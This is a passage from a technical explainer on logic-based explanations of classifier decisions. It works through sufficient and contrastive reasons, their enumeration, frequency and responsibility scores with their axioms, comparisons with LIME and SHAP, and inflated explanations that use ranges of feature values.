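| Only a₁ and b₁ off | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| All a on, z and all b off | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |

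In the last two rows, the necessary features together form the only reason, so the split is a complete explanation. The split is therefore least informative in the cases with the most reasons, which are the cases it is meant to summarise.

Defenders can reply that an empty list of necessary features is informative too, because it means that no change to a single feature can overturn the decision. A single reason such as {z} doesn't show this, and someone who sees only {z} might think that the approval depends on the signature.

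The stronger reply is that a feature is irrelevant, meaning that it is missing from every reason, even if there are billions. A feature missing from one reason may still be in another. An irrelevant feature is also in no contrastive explanation, so if the decision cannot change when some set of other features varies, it still cannot change when the irrelevant feature varies too. Someone checking whether a sensitive feature influenced a decision needs this kind of result. But the result applies only to the instance being explained. In the second row of the table, z is irrelevant, although it is necessary for about 94% of all inputs.

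The reply also depends on some features being irrelevant, and in the fully redundant case none are. Separating the signature from the documents in that case requires a finer measure, such as the share of reasons that contain each feature.

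## Reporting all the reasons, or how often each feature occurs

The share of reasons that contain a feature depends on the whole set of reasons. A program can list every reason, but for some classifiers it can write the set in a shorter form or count the reasons without listing them.

### Listing every reason for the orchid

The usual way to list reasons is a search called MARCO, which comes from research on sets of constraints that can't all hold at once. It can run in two directions. For boosted trees, we saw a version that proposes contrastive explanations and finds a reason whenever a proposal fails. The opposite version proposes reasons, and finds a contrastive explanation whenever a proposal fails. It repeats these steps:

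1. Propose a minimal set of features that hits every contrastive explanation found so far and isn't yet on the list of reasons.
2. Check whether the set is sufficient. If it is, record it as a reason.
3. If it isn't, free all the other features, then fix them again one at a time as long as the decision can still change. The features that stay free are a new contrastive explanation.

Here is a full example for the orchid with all four features. The decision tree outputs yes when x₄ is on and either x₁ is on or x₂ and x₃ are both on.

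| Round | Proposed set | Sufficient? | What the program records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty set | no | contrastive explanation {x₄} |
| 2 | {x₄} | no | contrastive explanation {x₁, x₃} |
| 3 | {x₁, x₄} | yes | reason {x₁, x₄} |
| 4 | {x₃, x₄} | no | contrastive explanation {x₁, x₂} |
| 5 | {x₂, x₃, x₄} | yes | reason {x₂, x₃, x₄} |
| 6 | none left | | the search ends |

In round 2 the program fixes x₄ and frees x₁, x₂ and x₃. Fixing x₁ again would guarantee the yes, so x₁ stays free. The program can fix x₂, because the plant still gets a no if x₁ and x₃ are off. Fixing x₃ as well would guarantee the yes, so x₃ also stays free, and the result is {x₁, x₃}.

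A proposal that passes the check has no superfluous features, because removing any one of its features would make it miss a contrastive explanation. The list is also complete when the search ends. Any reason hits all the contrastive explanations found, so it contains one of their minimal hitting sets. By then every minimal hitting set is on the list as a reason, and no reason contains another, so the reason must be that set.

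Either direction takes one round for each reason and one for each contrastive explanation, so the 21-feature example takes 1,035 rounds. Yet on small pictures and short texts, proposing reasons was several times faster than proposing contrastive explanations, so the time per round must differ. A successful proposal takes one check, while a failed one takes a check for each feature that the program tries to remove. The checks also differ in difficulty. To remove a feature while reducing a set to a reason, the solver has to prove that no input changes the decision. When reducing a set to a contrastive explanation, it only has to find one input that does. Yu and colleagues give this difference as a motive for preferring to extract contrastive explanations when those are small.

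### Linear classifiers, where the list comes with a guarantee

For general classifiers, nothing limits how long the search may take to find its next reason. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, proved that for linear classifiers the time between reasons grows only about as fast as n log n, where n is the number of features.

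Their method extends the sorting method for smallest reasons. An example is the earlier classifier with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, which outputs yes if the total is at least 4, applied to an instance with all four features on.

- The program picks features in order of decreasing weight until they guarantee the yes. The first reason is {x₁}.
- It rules out x₁ and checks whether the others could still reach 4. They add up to 6, so it picks x₂ and x₃, which gives {x₂, x₃}.
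- It rules out x₃ but keeps x₂. With x₄ the total is exactly 4, which gives {x₂, x₄}.
- It rules out x₂ as well. The remaining weights, 2 and 1, can't reach 4, so there are no more reasons.

The program only continues when the remaining weights are large enough to complete a reason, so it never searches a branch without one. The sets it finds also have no unnecessary features. The last feature picked has the smallest weight, and the set was insufficient without it, so removing any other feature instead would also make the set insufficient.

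The same method works for naive Bayes classifiers. A naive Bayes classifier multiplies the overall probability of each class by the probability of each feature value within that class, and chooses the class with the highest product. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each feature adds to or subtracts from the winning class's lead, as in a linear classifier.

Marques-Silva and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on 37 datasets with up to 32 columns and explained 94,174 instances, stopping at a million reasons for each. Each instance took 0.23 seconds on average and at most 12 seconds. They found an average of 29,207.5 reasons per instance, an underestimate because of the cap. They compared this with the older approach, which first converts the classifier into a logical diagram. In a version with only yes/no features, the conversion finished for 9 of the 37 classifiers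 within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory.

Listing all the reasons can be slow even when finding one is fast. In *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) study finite automata, simple machines that read a word one character at a time and then accept or reject it. The features are the positions in the word. Finding one reason is fast even for long words, but when they tried to list all the reasons why automata rejected paths through mazes, about 1,000 problem instances hit the 600-second time limit.

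### One formula instead of a list

Darwiche and Hirth's complete reason joins all the sufficient reasons by "or", but it doesn't have to be a long list. Any logically equivalent formula will do. For the 21-feature example with everything on, the complete reason is

z or ((a₁ or b₁) and (a₂ or b₂) and … and (a₁₀ or b₁₀)),

where each letter means that the feature keeps its value from the instance. This formula mentions each feature once. The list of 1,025 reasons mentions features 10,241 times.

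The formula also makes it easy to test whether a set of features is sufficient. A set is sufficient exactly when the formula is true with the set's features counted as true and all others as false. For example, {a₁, b₁, z} is sufficient because it contains z, but the nine documents a₁ to a₉ are not, because none of them belongs to the tenth pair.

There is a direct way to write the complete reason for a decision tree. A set is sufficient when it hits every contrastive explanation, so we can join the features within each contrastive explanation by "or" and then join the results by "and". For the orchid this gives

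x₄ and (x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or x₃),

which simplifies to x₄ and (x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)).

A nested formula can be short even when the reasons and the contrastive explanations are both numerous. Suppose a classifier has 40 features and outputs yes if both features are on in at least one of ten pairs and at least one feature is on in each of ten other pairs. With all 40 on, there are 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 reasons and 1,024 + 10 = 1,034 contrastive explanations, but the formula contains each feature only once. A circuit can be shorter still because it can reuse its parts. Ji and Darwiche use circuits to derive the complete reasons of random forests.

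A short formula isn't always easy to read, though. Audemard and colleagues doubt that a person can understand the complete reason for a decision that has a huge number of reasons. For their trees that tell a 3 from an 8, a typical formula written with contrastive explanations would join about 62 groups of about three pixels each. A program can use this formula to test any set of pixels instantly, but a person would struggle to learn much from it.

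### The list of contrastive explanations

The contrastive explanations determine the reasons, so a list of them contains the same information as a list of reasons. For a decision tree this list is always manageable, because each contrastive explanation comes from a path to the opposite output, so there are never more of them than such paths. The table shows how much shorter this list can be than the list of reasons, using medians over the decisions in Audemard and colleagues' experiments.

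| Dataset | Reasons | Contrastive explanations | Features in a contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 16 | 13 | 2 |
| Farm ads | 1,177.5 | 59 | 2 |
| MNIST, 3 against 8 | 14,849,376 | 62 | 3 |
| Lending loan | 4.6 × 10¹⁴ | 157 | 3 |
| Adult | often too many to count | 201 | 4 |

In the 21-feature example, the list is short enough for a person to read. It consists of the ten sets {z, aᵢ, bᵢ}, from which the applicant can see that the approval can fail only if the director's signature and both documents for some requirement are lost. The applicant can also see that the signature protects against every possible loss of documents, which no list of optional features could show.

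However, the list only shows what could overturn the decision. To find a sufficient reason, which guarantees the decision, a reader has to pick features until every set on the list contains at least one of them. Checking a proposed sufficient reason is easier, because the reader only has to confirm that it shares a feature with each set.

The reasons can also be the shorter list. Suppose an office approves any application that includes both documents from at least one of k pairs, and an applicant submits all 2k documents. The decision has k reasons, one for each pair, but 2ᵏ contrastive explanations, because overturning it requires removing one document from every pair. Ten pairs give 10 reasons and 1,024 contrastive explanations. Cuartas Granada and colleagues found an average of 50 reasons and 255 contrastive explanations per word for their automata, so the reasons were usually the shorter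 list there.

### Three scores

A score for each feature is much shorter than either list. The simplest is the frequency score, the share of reasons that contain the feature:

frequency of i = (number of reasons that contain i) / (number of reasons).

Audemard and colleagues call the percentage of explanations that use a feature its explanatory importance. Yu and colleagues call it formal feature attribution and argue that it is easy to explain to non-experts because it is just a percentage. A feature is necessary if every explanation uses it and irrelevant if none does. For pictures, a heat map can show the percentages.

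Yu and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a feature that appears in two-feature reasons seems more important than one that appears in equally many ten-feature reasons. Their length-weighted score therefore adds 1/|S| instead of 1 for each reason S that contains the feature, where |S| is the number of features in S, and still divides the sum by the number of reasons.

Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, add a responsibility index, based on a measure of how strongly a cause contributes to an effect. It considers only the shortest reason that contains the feature:

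responsibility of i = 1 / (number of features in the shortest reason that contains i),

or 0 if no reason contains it. The orchid's reasons, {x₁, x₄} and {x₂, x₃, x₄}, give these scores:

| Feature | Frequency | Length-weighted | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₄ | 1 | 5/12 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| x₃ | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The length-weighted scores always add up to 1, because a total of 1 is split among the features of each reason. The frequency scores add up to the average length of a reason, which is 2.5 here.

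Biradar and colleagues illustrate the need for scores with a loan classifier. It approves applicants who are over 20 and want the loan for education, or who have a credit score above 700, or who have more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all these conditions has three reasons: {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. They argue that the credit score is more relevant than age because it is sufficient alone. The frequency score doesn't reflect this, since each of the four features appears in exactly one of the three reasons and so scores 1/3. The length-weighted score is 1/3 for the credit score and 1/6 for age, and responsibility is 1 for the credit score and 1/2 for age.

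### What the axioms settle

Biradar and colleagues defend their scores with axioms, which are properties that a good score should have. They take two of the scores from the study of voting power, where the counterpart of a sufficient reason is a coalition that wins but would lose if any one member left. A feature's Holler-Packel index is the number of reasons that contain it, and its Deegan-Packel index is the sum of 1/|S| over those reasons S. Dividing these indices by the total number of reasons gives the frequency and length-weighted scores.

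Both indices have the following properties:

- **Symmetry.** Renumbering the features doesn't change their scores.
- **Null feature.** A feature that is in no reason scores 0.
- **Minimal monotonicity.** If all the reasons that contain a feature for one decision are also reasons for another decision, the feature's score is at least as high for the other decision. If exactly the same reasons contain it, its scores are equal.

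The fourth property fixes the sum of the scores. If the sum must be the total number of times features appear in the reasons, the only score with all four properties is the Holler-Packel index. If it must be the number of reasons, the only one is the Deegan-Packel index. The other three properties give no reason to prefer either sum, so the theorems don't settle which index to use.

Responsibility has its own axioms, which still include symmetry and the null feature property. If the shortest reason containing one feature is shorter than the shortest reason containing another, the first feature must not score lower. A feature must score 1 if the only reason containing it consists of that feature alone. If we merge several relevant features into one, the merged feature must not score more than the sum of their scores.

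Biradar and colleagues prove that no score can satisfy symmetry, the null feature property and minimal monotonicity while always adding up to 1, which would let each feature's score be read as its share of the decision. To see why, we can compare the classifier "x₁", which ignores x₂, with the classifier "x₁ or x₂" when both features are on.

For "x₁", the only reason is {x₁}, so x₂ scores 0 and x₁ must score 1. For "x₁ or x₂", symmetry requires both features to score 1/2. But in both cases the only reason containing x₁ is {x₁}, so minimal monotonicity requires x₁ to have the same score in both.

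This also affects the scores that Yu and colleagues use. Biradar and colleagues describe them as corresponding exactly to the two voting indices, and within a single decision the scores and indices rank the features identically. But the scores are divided by the number of reasons, which breaks minimal monotonicity. In the example above, the frequency of x₁ falls from 1 to 1/2 although x₁ is in the same reasons as before. The axioms therefore support the raw counts but not the frequencies, and we can't safely compare a feature's frequency across decisions.

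### Why frequencies are hard to compute

A feature has a frequency above 0 exactly when it is relevant, so computing frequencies is at least as hard as deciding relevance. Computing them can be hard even when deciding relevance is easy. Yu and colleagues prove in their follow-up that computing a feature's frequency from a complete list of contrastive explanations is #P-hard, even if each explanation has only two features.

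We can again draw such a decision as a graph, with a line for each contrastive explanation. The reasons are then the graph's minimal covers, the minimal sets of points that touch every line. Counting minimal covers is #P-complete, so to prove that frequencies are hard to compute, it is enough to show that a fast method for computing them would give a fast method for counting covers.

Suppose we want to know the number N of minimal covers of a graph H. We add a new point v and join it to every point of H, and then count the minimal covers of the larger graph:

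- If a cover contains v, the new lines all have an end in it, so the rest of the cover must be a minimal cover of H. This gives N covers. In each of them v is needed, because a minimal cover of H always leaves out at least one point.
- If a cover doesn't contain v, it must contain every point of H to touch all the new lines. This gives one cover.

The frequency of v is therefore p = N/(N + 1), so N = p/(1 − p). For example, if H is a single line, it has two minimal covers. Adding v makes a triangle, where v is in two of the three minimal covers, so p = 2/3 and N = (2/3)/(1/3) = 2.

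Yu and colleagues' proof is more complicated and contains a mistake. They join two copies of the graph and combine two frequencies, but they wrongly assume that the part of a cover inside one copy must itself be minimal. For three points in a row, with v at one end, their formula gives 4 minimal covers instead of 2. The construction with one added point still proves the theorem.

In practice, frequencies for decision trees are often easy to compute. Audemard and colleagues' circuit lets us count the reasons for a decision without listing them. If we set a feature's variable to true and count again, we get the number of reasons that contain the feature, and dividing this by the total number of reasons gives the feature's frequency. Their times for counting reasons already include this step.

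Responsibility doesn't require counting, but it is still hard to compute. The highest responsibility of any feature is 1 divided by the length of the smallest reason, so computing every feature's responsibility is at least as hard as finding that length, which is NP-hard for decision trees. Biradar and colleagues compute all three scores by listing every reason.

### Estimating frequencies from part of the list

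If there isn't time to list every reason, a program can stop early and compute frequencies from the reasons it has found. The estimate depends on which reasons it finds first. In the 21-feature example, deletion with random orders returns {z} about 73% of the time, so the share of runs that return {z} would be a very poor estimate of z's frequency among all the reasons.

The direction of the MARCO search also affects which reasons are found first. Proposing reasons is faster overall, but consecutive proposals tend to resemble each other, so the early ones give a one-sided picture. Proposing contrastive explanations instead produces diverse early reasons, because each failed proposal leads to a new reason that avoids at least one feature from every reason found so far.

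Yu and colleagues combine the two directions in their follow-up. The program starts by proposing contrastive explanations and later switches to proposing reasons, keeping everything it has found. It switches when either of these conditions holds:

- the last 50 reasons are on average at least twice as long as the last 50 contrastive explanations;
- the length of the newest contrastive explanation is within one feature of the average of the last 50.

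They tested this on the 75 small pictures and short texts. Proposing only contrastive explanations gave better estimates than proposing only reasons for about the first 4% of the time that the slowest method needed, and worse ones after that. The combined method stayed close to whichever was ahead. It took 58 minutes on average to find every reason, compared with 54 minutes for proposing only reasons, so it improves the early estimates but doesn't reduce the total time.

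### How far LIME and SHAP are from the frequency score

Yu and colleagues compared the frequency score with SHAP and with LIME, which samples inputs near the instance and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs. They took the absolute values of the LIME and SHAP scores, rescaled them to between 0 and 1, and added up the differences from the exact frequencies over all features. The next table shows the results for 10 × 10 pixel pictures, averaged over 15 pictures per task. The last three rows are for frequencies estimated from the reasons found within the given time.

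| Method | 1 against 3 | 1 against 7 | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 11.50 | 12.64 | 17.32 |
| SHAP | 10.07 | 8.28 | 17.90 |
| Frequency, 10 seconds | 5.74 | 4.16 | 5.37 |
| Frequency, 2 minutes | 4.62 | 2.50 | 3.39 |
| Frequency, 20 minutes | 2.67 | 1.01 | 1.64 |

The table measures how far LIME and SHAP are from the frequency score, so it shows only that the methods disagree. If SHAP were the reference, the frequency score would be just as far off. Yu and colleagues call these distances errors and conclude that LIME and SHAP are quite erroneous, but they also draw a more careful conclusion, which depends on accepting the frequency score as the correct measure.

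Part of the distance may also come from a difference in scale. Suppose a classifier outputs yes if at least one of ten features is on, and all ten are on. Each feature has a frequency of 1/10. If another method gives all ten features the same score and the scores are divided by the largest one, each feature gets a 1. The distance is then 9, although both methods treat the features as equally important.

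Comparing rankings avoids this problem. Yu and colleagues use Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. On the small pictures, LIME's agreement with the exact frequencies was between −0.33 and −0.02, and SHAP's was between 0.24 and 0.48. The 10-second estimates reached 0.49 to 0.58, so SHAP's ranking was almost as close as the estimate for telling a 1 from a 3. On 11 tabular datasets, both LIME and SHAP stayed between −0.39 and 0.27. Differences in scale therefore don't fully explain the disagreement.

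For pictures of 28 × 28 pixels, the only reference for comparison was the estimate after two hours. The shorter estimates came closer to it than LIME and SHAP did, but this is weak evidence that they are close to the exact frequencies, because they share some of their reasons with the two-hour estimate. Yu and colleagues leave open whether the estimates always converge quickly.

An earlier comparison looked more favourable to SHAP. Marques-Silva and colleagues counted how many of SHAP's top five features were among the five most common features in the reasons of naive Bayes classifiers, and found substantial overlap in most cases. This test is more lenient, especially for tables with few columns. With 12 columns, two random lists of five features share about two on average.

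For the man whose predicted income was under $50,000, LIME and SHAP both gave weight to his relationship status, which is in neither of his two reasons. This disagreement doesn't depend on how we count reasons. But a feature can affect a boosted-tree model's total without ever being needed for the class, so a method that explains the total isn't necessarily wrong to give it weight.

A test with a known answer gives better evidence. Biradar and colleagues used classifiers that other researchers had designed to fool LIME and SHAP. Such a classifier first predicts whether an input is real data. If so, it bases its decision on a sensitive feature such as race. Otherwise it uses harmless features. LIME and SHAP rely on artificial inputs, so their explanations mostly reflect the harmless rule.

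On the COMPAS data, with two invented harmless features, LIME never ranked race first, while the frequency score ranked it first for 84.5% of the defendants. For the classifier designed against SHAP, SHAP ranked race first in 41.6% of cases and the frequency score in 86.7%. Responsibility ranked race first more often, in 92.1% and 94.6% of cases, but it also produced many ties. It ranked each of the two harmless features first in about 60% of cases, compared with about 15% for the frequency score. Responsibility and the frequency score both exposed the use of race, but the frequency score separated race more clearly from the other features.

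### Whether frequency is an unbiased measure

Cuartas Granada and colleagues describe the frequency score as an unbiased measure of how much each feature influences a decision. The exact frequency is unbiased in the sense that it does not depend on the order in which the program tries the features, as a single reason does. But counting every reason equally favours features whose partners in a reason are easy to replace, because each replacement creates another reason.

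The effect can be large. In the 21-feature example with every feature on, each document is in 512 of the 1,025 reasons, while the signature z is in only one.

| Feature | Frequency | Length-weighted | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| z (the signature) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| each document | 0.4995 | 0.04995 | 1/10 |

The signature alone guarantees approval, yet it has the lowest frequency of all 21 features, about 1/500 of a document's. The length-weighted score reduces the gap by a factor of ten, but each document still scores 51 times as much as the signature. Adding an eleventh requirement with two documents would roughly halve the signature's frequency, although the signature would still guarantee approval. Responsibility ranks the signature first in every version.

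The automata paper contains a similar case. A word there describes a path of 13 steps through a maze, and the automaton rejects it because the path doesn't reach the exit. There are eight reasons for this:

- {13};
- {8, 9}, {8, 10} and {8, 11};
- {7, 11}, {9, 11}, {10, 11} and {11, 12}.

Step 13 is sufficient alone, because no path of this length that ends with a move to the right gets out. Yet it appears in only 1/8 of the reasons, while step 11 appears in 5/8, and Cuartas Granada and colleagues call step 11 the most important. That is fair if "important" means appearing in the most reasons, but step 13 does the most to guarantee the rejection.

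A feature's frequency can even rise as the feature becomes weaker. Suppose a classifier outputs yes when at least t of its 21 features are on, and all 21 are on. Each feature then has a frequency of t/21. With t = 1, any one feature guarantees a yes, and the frequency is about 0.05. With t = 11, a feature needs ten others, and the frequency is about 0.52. Between these two cases, responsibility falls from 1 to 1/11.

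Responsibility also loses information, because it uses only one of the reasons that contain a feature. Greg, the applicant from the first section, was admitted for two reasons: the exam with his earlier application, and the exam with his work experience. All three features have a responsibility of 1/2, so the score doesn't show that he needed the exam but could have done without either of the others. The frequency score does show this, because it is 1 for the exam and 1/2 for each of the others.

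Audemard and colleagues' definition also allows frequencies over contrastive explanations, which are quick to compute for decision trees. In the 21-feature example, this gives z a score of 1 and each document 1/10, the same as responsibility. But for the orchid, whose contrastive explanations are {x₄}, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, it gives x₁ a score of 2/3 and x₄ only 1/3, although x₄ is the only feature that can overturn the decision alone. Having two possible partners raises x₁'s score, just as having several partners raises the documents' scores when we count reasons.

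## Reporting ranges of values instead of exact values

All the reports so far fix the features in a reason at the instance's exact values. This suits yes/no features, but it makes reasons over numeric features very narrow. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, give the example of a patient who is 1.825 m tall. A reason that contains this height applies only to people of exactly that height, not to someone a centimetre shorter. It would be more informative to know that the decision stays the same for any height between 1.75 m and 1.84 m.

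Izza and colleagues call a reason with ranges like this an inflated explanation. It starts from a sufficient reason S and replaces the exact value of each feature i in S with a set Eᵢ of values that includes vᵢ. The sets must still guarantee the decision:

for every input x: if xᵢ is in Eᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v).

Each set must also be as large as possible, so adding any value to it while keeping the others the same breaks the guarantee. For an ordered feature such as height, the set is a range. Features outside S can still take any value.

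No set can grow to include all of its feature's values. If one did, the rest of S would guarantee the decision without that feature, and S would not be a sufficient reason. The set for a yes/no feature therefore can't widen, because adding the other value would include both. Ranges add nothing to the reasons for the orchid or for the 21-feature example.

### Widening one feature at a time

The program first finds a reason with the deletion method, then widens the reason's features one after another. If a feature's values have no order, the program adds them one at a time to the feature's set of allowed values. After each addition, it checks whether the reason is still sufficient with the sets in place of exact values, and removes the new value if the decision could change.

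One example in the paper is a list of rules that predicts accident risk from a driver's age group and the colour of the car. Adults are a low risk, while juniors and seniors are a high risk if the car is red, blue, green or black and a low risk if it is silver or white. For a junior with a red car, the only reason for "high risk" contains both features. The program widens this reason by adding values, starting with age. It can add seniors but not adults, and then blue, green and black but not silver or white. The result is "a junior or senior with a red, blue, green or black car", which covers 8 of the 18 possible inputs, while the exact reason covers one.

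For an ordered feature, the program looks for the two ends of a range:

1. It checks whether the range can extend all the way up to the feature's highest possible value.
2. If not, it raises the upper end by a small fixed step until the check fails, and then goes back one step.
3. It does the same downwards for the lower end.

Decision trees and forests don't need a step size, because they treat all values between two neighbouring thresholds alike. The program can handle each interval as a single unordered value.

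### A student's grade

A longer example in the paper is a classifier that grades students. Every mark is between 0 and 10, and the score is

max(0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, project).

A score of at least 9 earns an A, and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. One student has 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and 8 in the project. The weighted sum is 1.5 + 6 + 0.5 = 8, the same as the project mark, so the student gets a B.

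The only sufficient reason is {quiz, project}. Both marks are necessary, because raising either to 10 would turn the B into an A. Together they are sufficient, because with 5 in the quiz the weighted sum can't exceed 1.5 + 6 + 1 = 8.5, and the project mark keeps the score at 8 or more.

We now widen the quiz mark first, in steps of 0.2:

- **Quiz, upwards.** With full marks in the exam and homework, the weighted sum is 0.3 × quiz + 7. A quiz mark of 6.6 gives 8.98, which is still a B, and 6.8 gives 9.04, which is an A. The range ends at 6.6.
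- **Quiz, downwards.** The project mark of 8 guarantees at least a B by itself, so the range goes down to 0.
- **Project, upwards.** A mark of 8.8 is still a B, and 9 is an A.
- **Project, downwards.** If all the other marks are 0, the project mark is the score, so it has to be at least 7.

A quiz mark in [0, 6.6] and a project mark in [7, 8.8] therefore guarantee a B. Izza and colleagues arrive at the same rule, but their steps give the quiz range as [3.4, 6.6] in one place and include the exam in the reason in another. They also say that a different order of features would lead to a different reason, which can't happen here because both features are necessary.

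The ranges contain information that the exact reason lacks. A lower quiz mark can never change this student's B, but a higher one can, and so can a higher or lower project mark. The rule also applies to many more students. If marks come in steps of 0.2, it covers 340 combinations (34 quiz marks times 10 project marks) instead of one.

### Ranges for random forests

Izza and colleagues trained random forests of 100 trees, with depths from 3 to 10, on 38 datasets. For each dataset they took up to 200 instances, found one reason for each and widened it. This took 7.11 seconds on average. The slowest dataset, wpbc, which covers breast cancer, averaged 144.48 seconds and accounts for more than half of the total. On half of the datasets, the average was below half a second. Izza and colleagues attribute the slow cases to numeric columns that the trees divide into very many intervals.

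The program widened nothing on mofn-3-7-10, threeOf9 and xd6, three datasets with only yes/no features. On the others, the average number of values or intervals it added ranged from 1.7 for a dataset about loans to 832 for one called magic.

In the version published in 2024, which covers 35 datasets, Izza and colleagues also compare the coverage of the widened reasons with that of the exact ones. The widened reasons covered about 5 times as many inputs for recidivism, 200 times as many for Adult and 5 × 10³⁸ times as many for a dataset called texture. (The text also mentions an average of 2 × 10³⁹, but no ratio in the table is that large.)

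Even a very large coverage ratio can leave the coverage small, because the exact reason covers almost no inputs. A reason for texture has 22.8 features on average, and if each can take 50 times as many values as before, the coverage grows by a factor of 50^22.8, or about 5 × 10³⁸. But a reason that allows half of the values of each of 23 features still covers only about one input in eight million.

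### The number of reasons stays the same

Ranges make each reason more informative, but they don't reduce the number of reasons. Every inflated explanation uses the features of some sufficient reason, and every sufficient reason gives at least one inflated explanation, even if none of its values can be widened. Izza and colleagues state as a proposition that the collection of feature sets is the same with ranges as without them. A decision with 10,000 sufficient reasons over the columns of a table therefore has at least 10,000 inflated explanations.

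A decision can have far more reasons when they use ranges instead of exact values, because one exact-value reason can be widened in many ways. Suppose a classifier has two features, x and y, each from 0 to 10, and outputs yes if x + y is at least 10. In this instance, both are 8. Neither feature is sufficient alone, because the other could fall to 0, so the only exact-value reason is {x, y}. By Darwiche and Hirth's standard, we may say that the classifier output yes "because" of x and y.

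There is no such single answer for the ranges. Consider the rule

x is at least t, and y is at least 10 − t,

for any t from 2 to 8. Each of these rules covers the instance and guarantees the yes. None of them can widen further, because lowering either limit would allow a sum below 10. A decision with one sufficient reason therefore has infinitely many inflated explanations.

The program finds only two of them. If it widens x first, with y fixed at 8, x can go down to 2. Then y can't go below 8, so the result is "x at least 2, y at least 8". Widening y first gives "x at least 8, y at least 2". The instance's total of 16 leaves 6 points to spare, and the feature widened first uses all of them. Each of the two rules covers an area of 16, out of 100 for all inputs. The rule with t = 5 divides the spare points equally and covers an area of 25, but neither order produces it.

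This problem arises when a high value of one feature in the reason can make up for a low value of another, as with x and y here. It didn't come up with the student's grade because, as long as the quiz and project marks both stay within their ranges, neither mark's limits depend on the other mark.

### Finding each range in one step

In *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026) try to make the method faster and improve how it divides the spare room among the features.

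Larger steps are faster because they need fewer sufficiency checks, but they can stop well short of the true limit. The student's grade takes 24 checks with steps of 0.2 and 42 with steps of 0.1, and the smaller steps only move the upper end of the project range from 8.8 to 8.9. Rocha Filho and colleagues' first method, Onestep, replaces the steps with one optimisation problem for each end of a range. To find the upper end, a solver looks for the lowest value above the instance's value at which the decision could change, and the range stops just below it. For the quiz mark, the solver would return 20/3, or about 6.67.

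Onestep still widens the features one after another, so for "x + y is at least 10" it returns the same two lopsided rules. The second method, Twostep, goes through the features twice. On the first pass it widens each range only a fraction p of the way, where the user sets p. On the second pass it widens each range as far as the others then allow.

With p = 0.5, and x before y, it works as follows for the instance (8, 8):

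- **First pass.** With y at 8, x could go down to 2, so Twostep takes it half of the way, to 5. With x at least 5, y could go down to 5, so it stops halfway, at 6.5.
- **Second pass.** With y at least 6.5, x can go down to 3.5. With x at least 3.5, y can't go below 6.5.

Both ranges extend up to 10, because raising x or y never turns a yes into a no. The rule "x at least 3.5, y at least 6.5" covers an area of 22.75, which is well above 16 but below 25. No other value of p gives a larger area in this example, because the lower limit for x is 2 + 6p(1 − p), which is never more than 3.5.

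Rocha Filho and colleagues tested the two methods on 12 datasets, with linear classifiers and neural networks. They report that Twostep's explanations covered up to 72.60% more instances than Onestep's and took 55.65% more time to compute. These figures don't measure the improvement over the original step-by-step method, because they used Onestep as the baseline instead. They say Onestep is faster and doesn't overshoot the limits.

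### Choosing the widest ranges

A more direct way to choose among inflated explanations is to pick the one with the largest coverage. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, argue that a person who gets only one explanation should get the one that applies most broadly, because it is the most likely to seem sensible.

A size measure is any function that gives a number to each region of inputs and never gives a region a smaller number than another region it contains. A maximum inflated explanation has the largest size among all the inflated explanations of the decision, whichever reason they come from. Reporting one therefore means choosing between reasons as well as between ranges.

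In one of their examples, a classifier predicts a high risk of a disease for people who are at least 60 years old and weigh at least 80 kg. Ages run from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150 kg. For a 65-year-old who weighs 85 kg, the widest explanation is an age from 60 to 80 and a weight from 80 to 150 kg. These ranges take up 1/3 of the age scale and 7/10 of the weight scale. If we measure size by multiplying these shares, the explanation covers about 23% of all inputs.

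An implicit hitting set method finds the widest explanation for a forest or a boosted-tree model, much like the search for a smallest reason. One solver proposes the largest remaining candidate region, and a second solver searches it for an input that the model classifies differently. If the second solver finds one, every later proposal must exclude that input.

Here is how such a search could go for "x + y is at least 10" and the instance (8, 8), if x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 10, which gives 121 possible inputs.

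| Round | Proposed region | Inputs covered | Input that gets a no | New condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | everything | 121 | (4, 5) | x at least 5 or y at least 6 |
| 2 | x at least 5 | 66 | (5, 4) | x at least 6 or y at least 5 |
| 3 | x at least 6 | 55 | (6, 3) | x at least 7 or y at least 4 |
| 4 | y at least 6 | 55 | (3, 6) | x at least 4 or y at least 7 |
| 5 | x at least 7 | 44 | (7, 2) | x at least 8 or y at least 3 |
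| 6 | y at least 7 | 44 | (2, 7) | x at least 3 or y at least 8 |
| 7 | x at least 5 and y at least 5 | 36 | none | |

The first region to pass is the largest possible, because each proposal is the largest region not yet ruled out, and the conditions only rule out regions that contain an input classified as no. Widening x first and then y would have given a region with 27 inputs. In the 2024 paper, Izza and colleagues conjectured that finding the best ranges is a harder problem than widening the features in a fixed order.

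Coverage settles the choice in this example, but it has limits as a general rule.

The widest ranges depend on the scale. Suppose x is the side of a square plot of land, again with any value from 0 to 10, and the table records its area, x², instead. The classifier makes the same decisions as before, but "x at least t" now covers (100 − t²)/100 of the scale instead of (10 − t)/10. This changes the widest rule from "x at least 5, y at least 5" to about "x at least 5.8, y at least 4.2". Measuring width by how many people in a dataset fall within the ranges would avoid this problem, but the widest rule would then depend on the dataset.

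**Ties remain.** For yes/no features, the reasons with the largest coverage are the smallest reasons, and a decision can have many of those.

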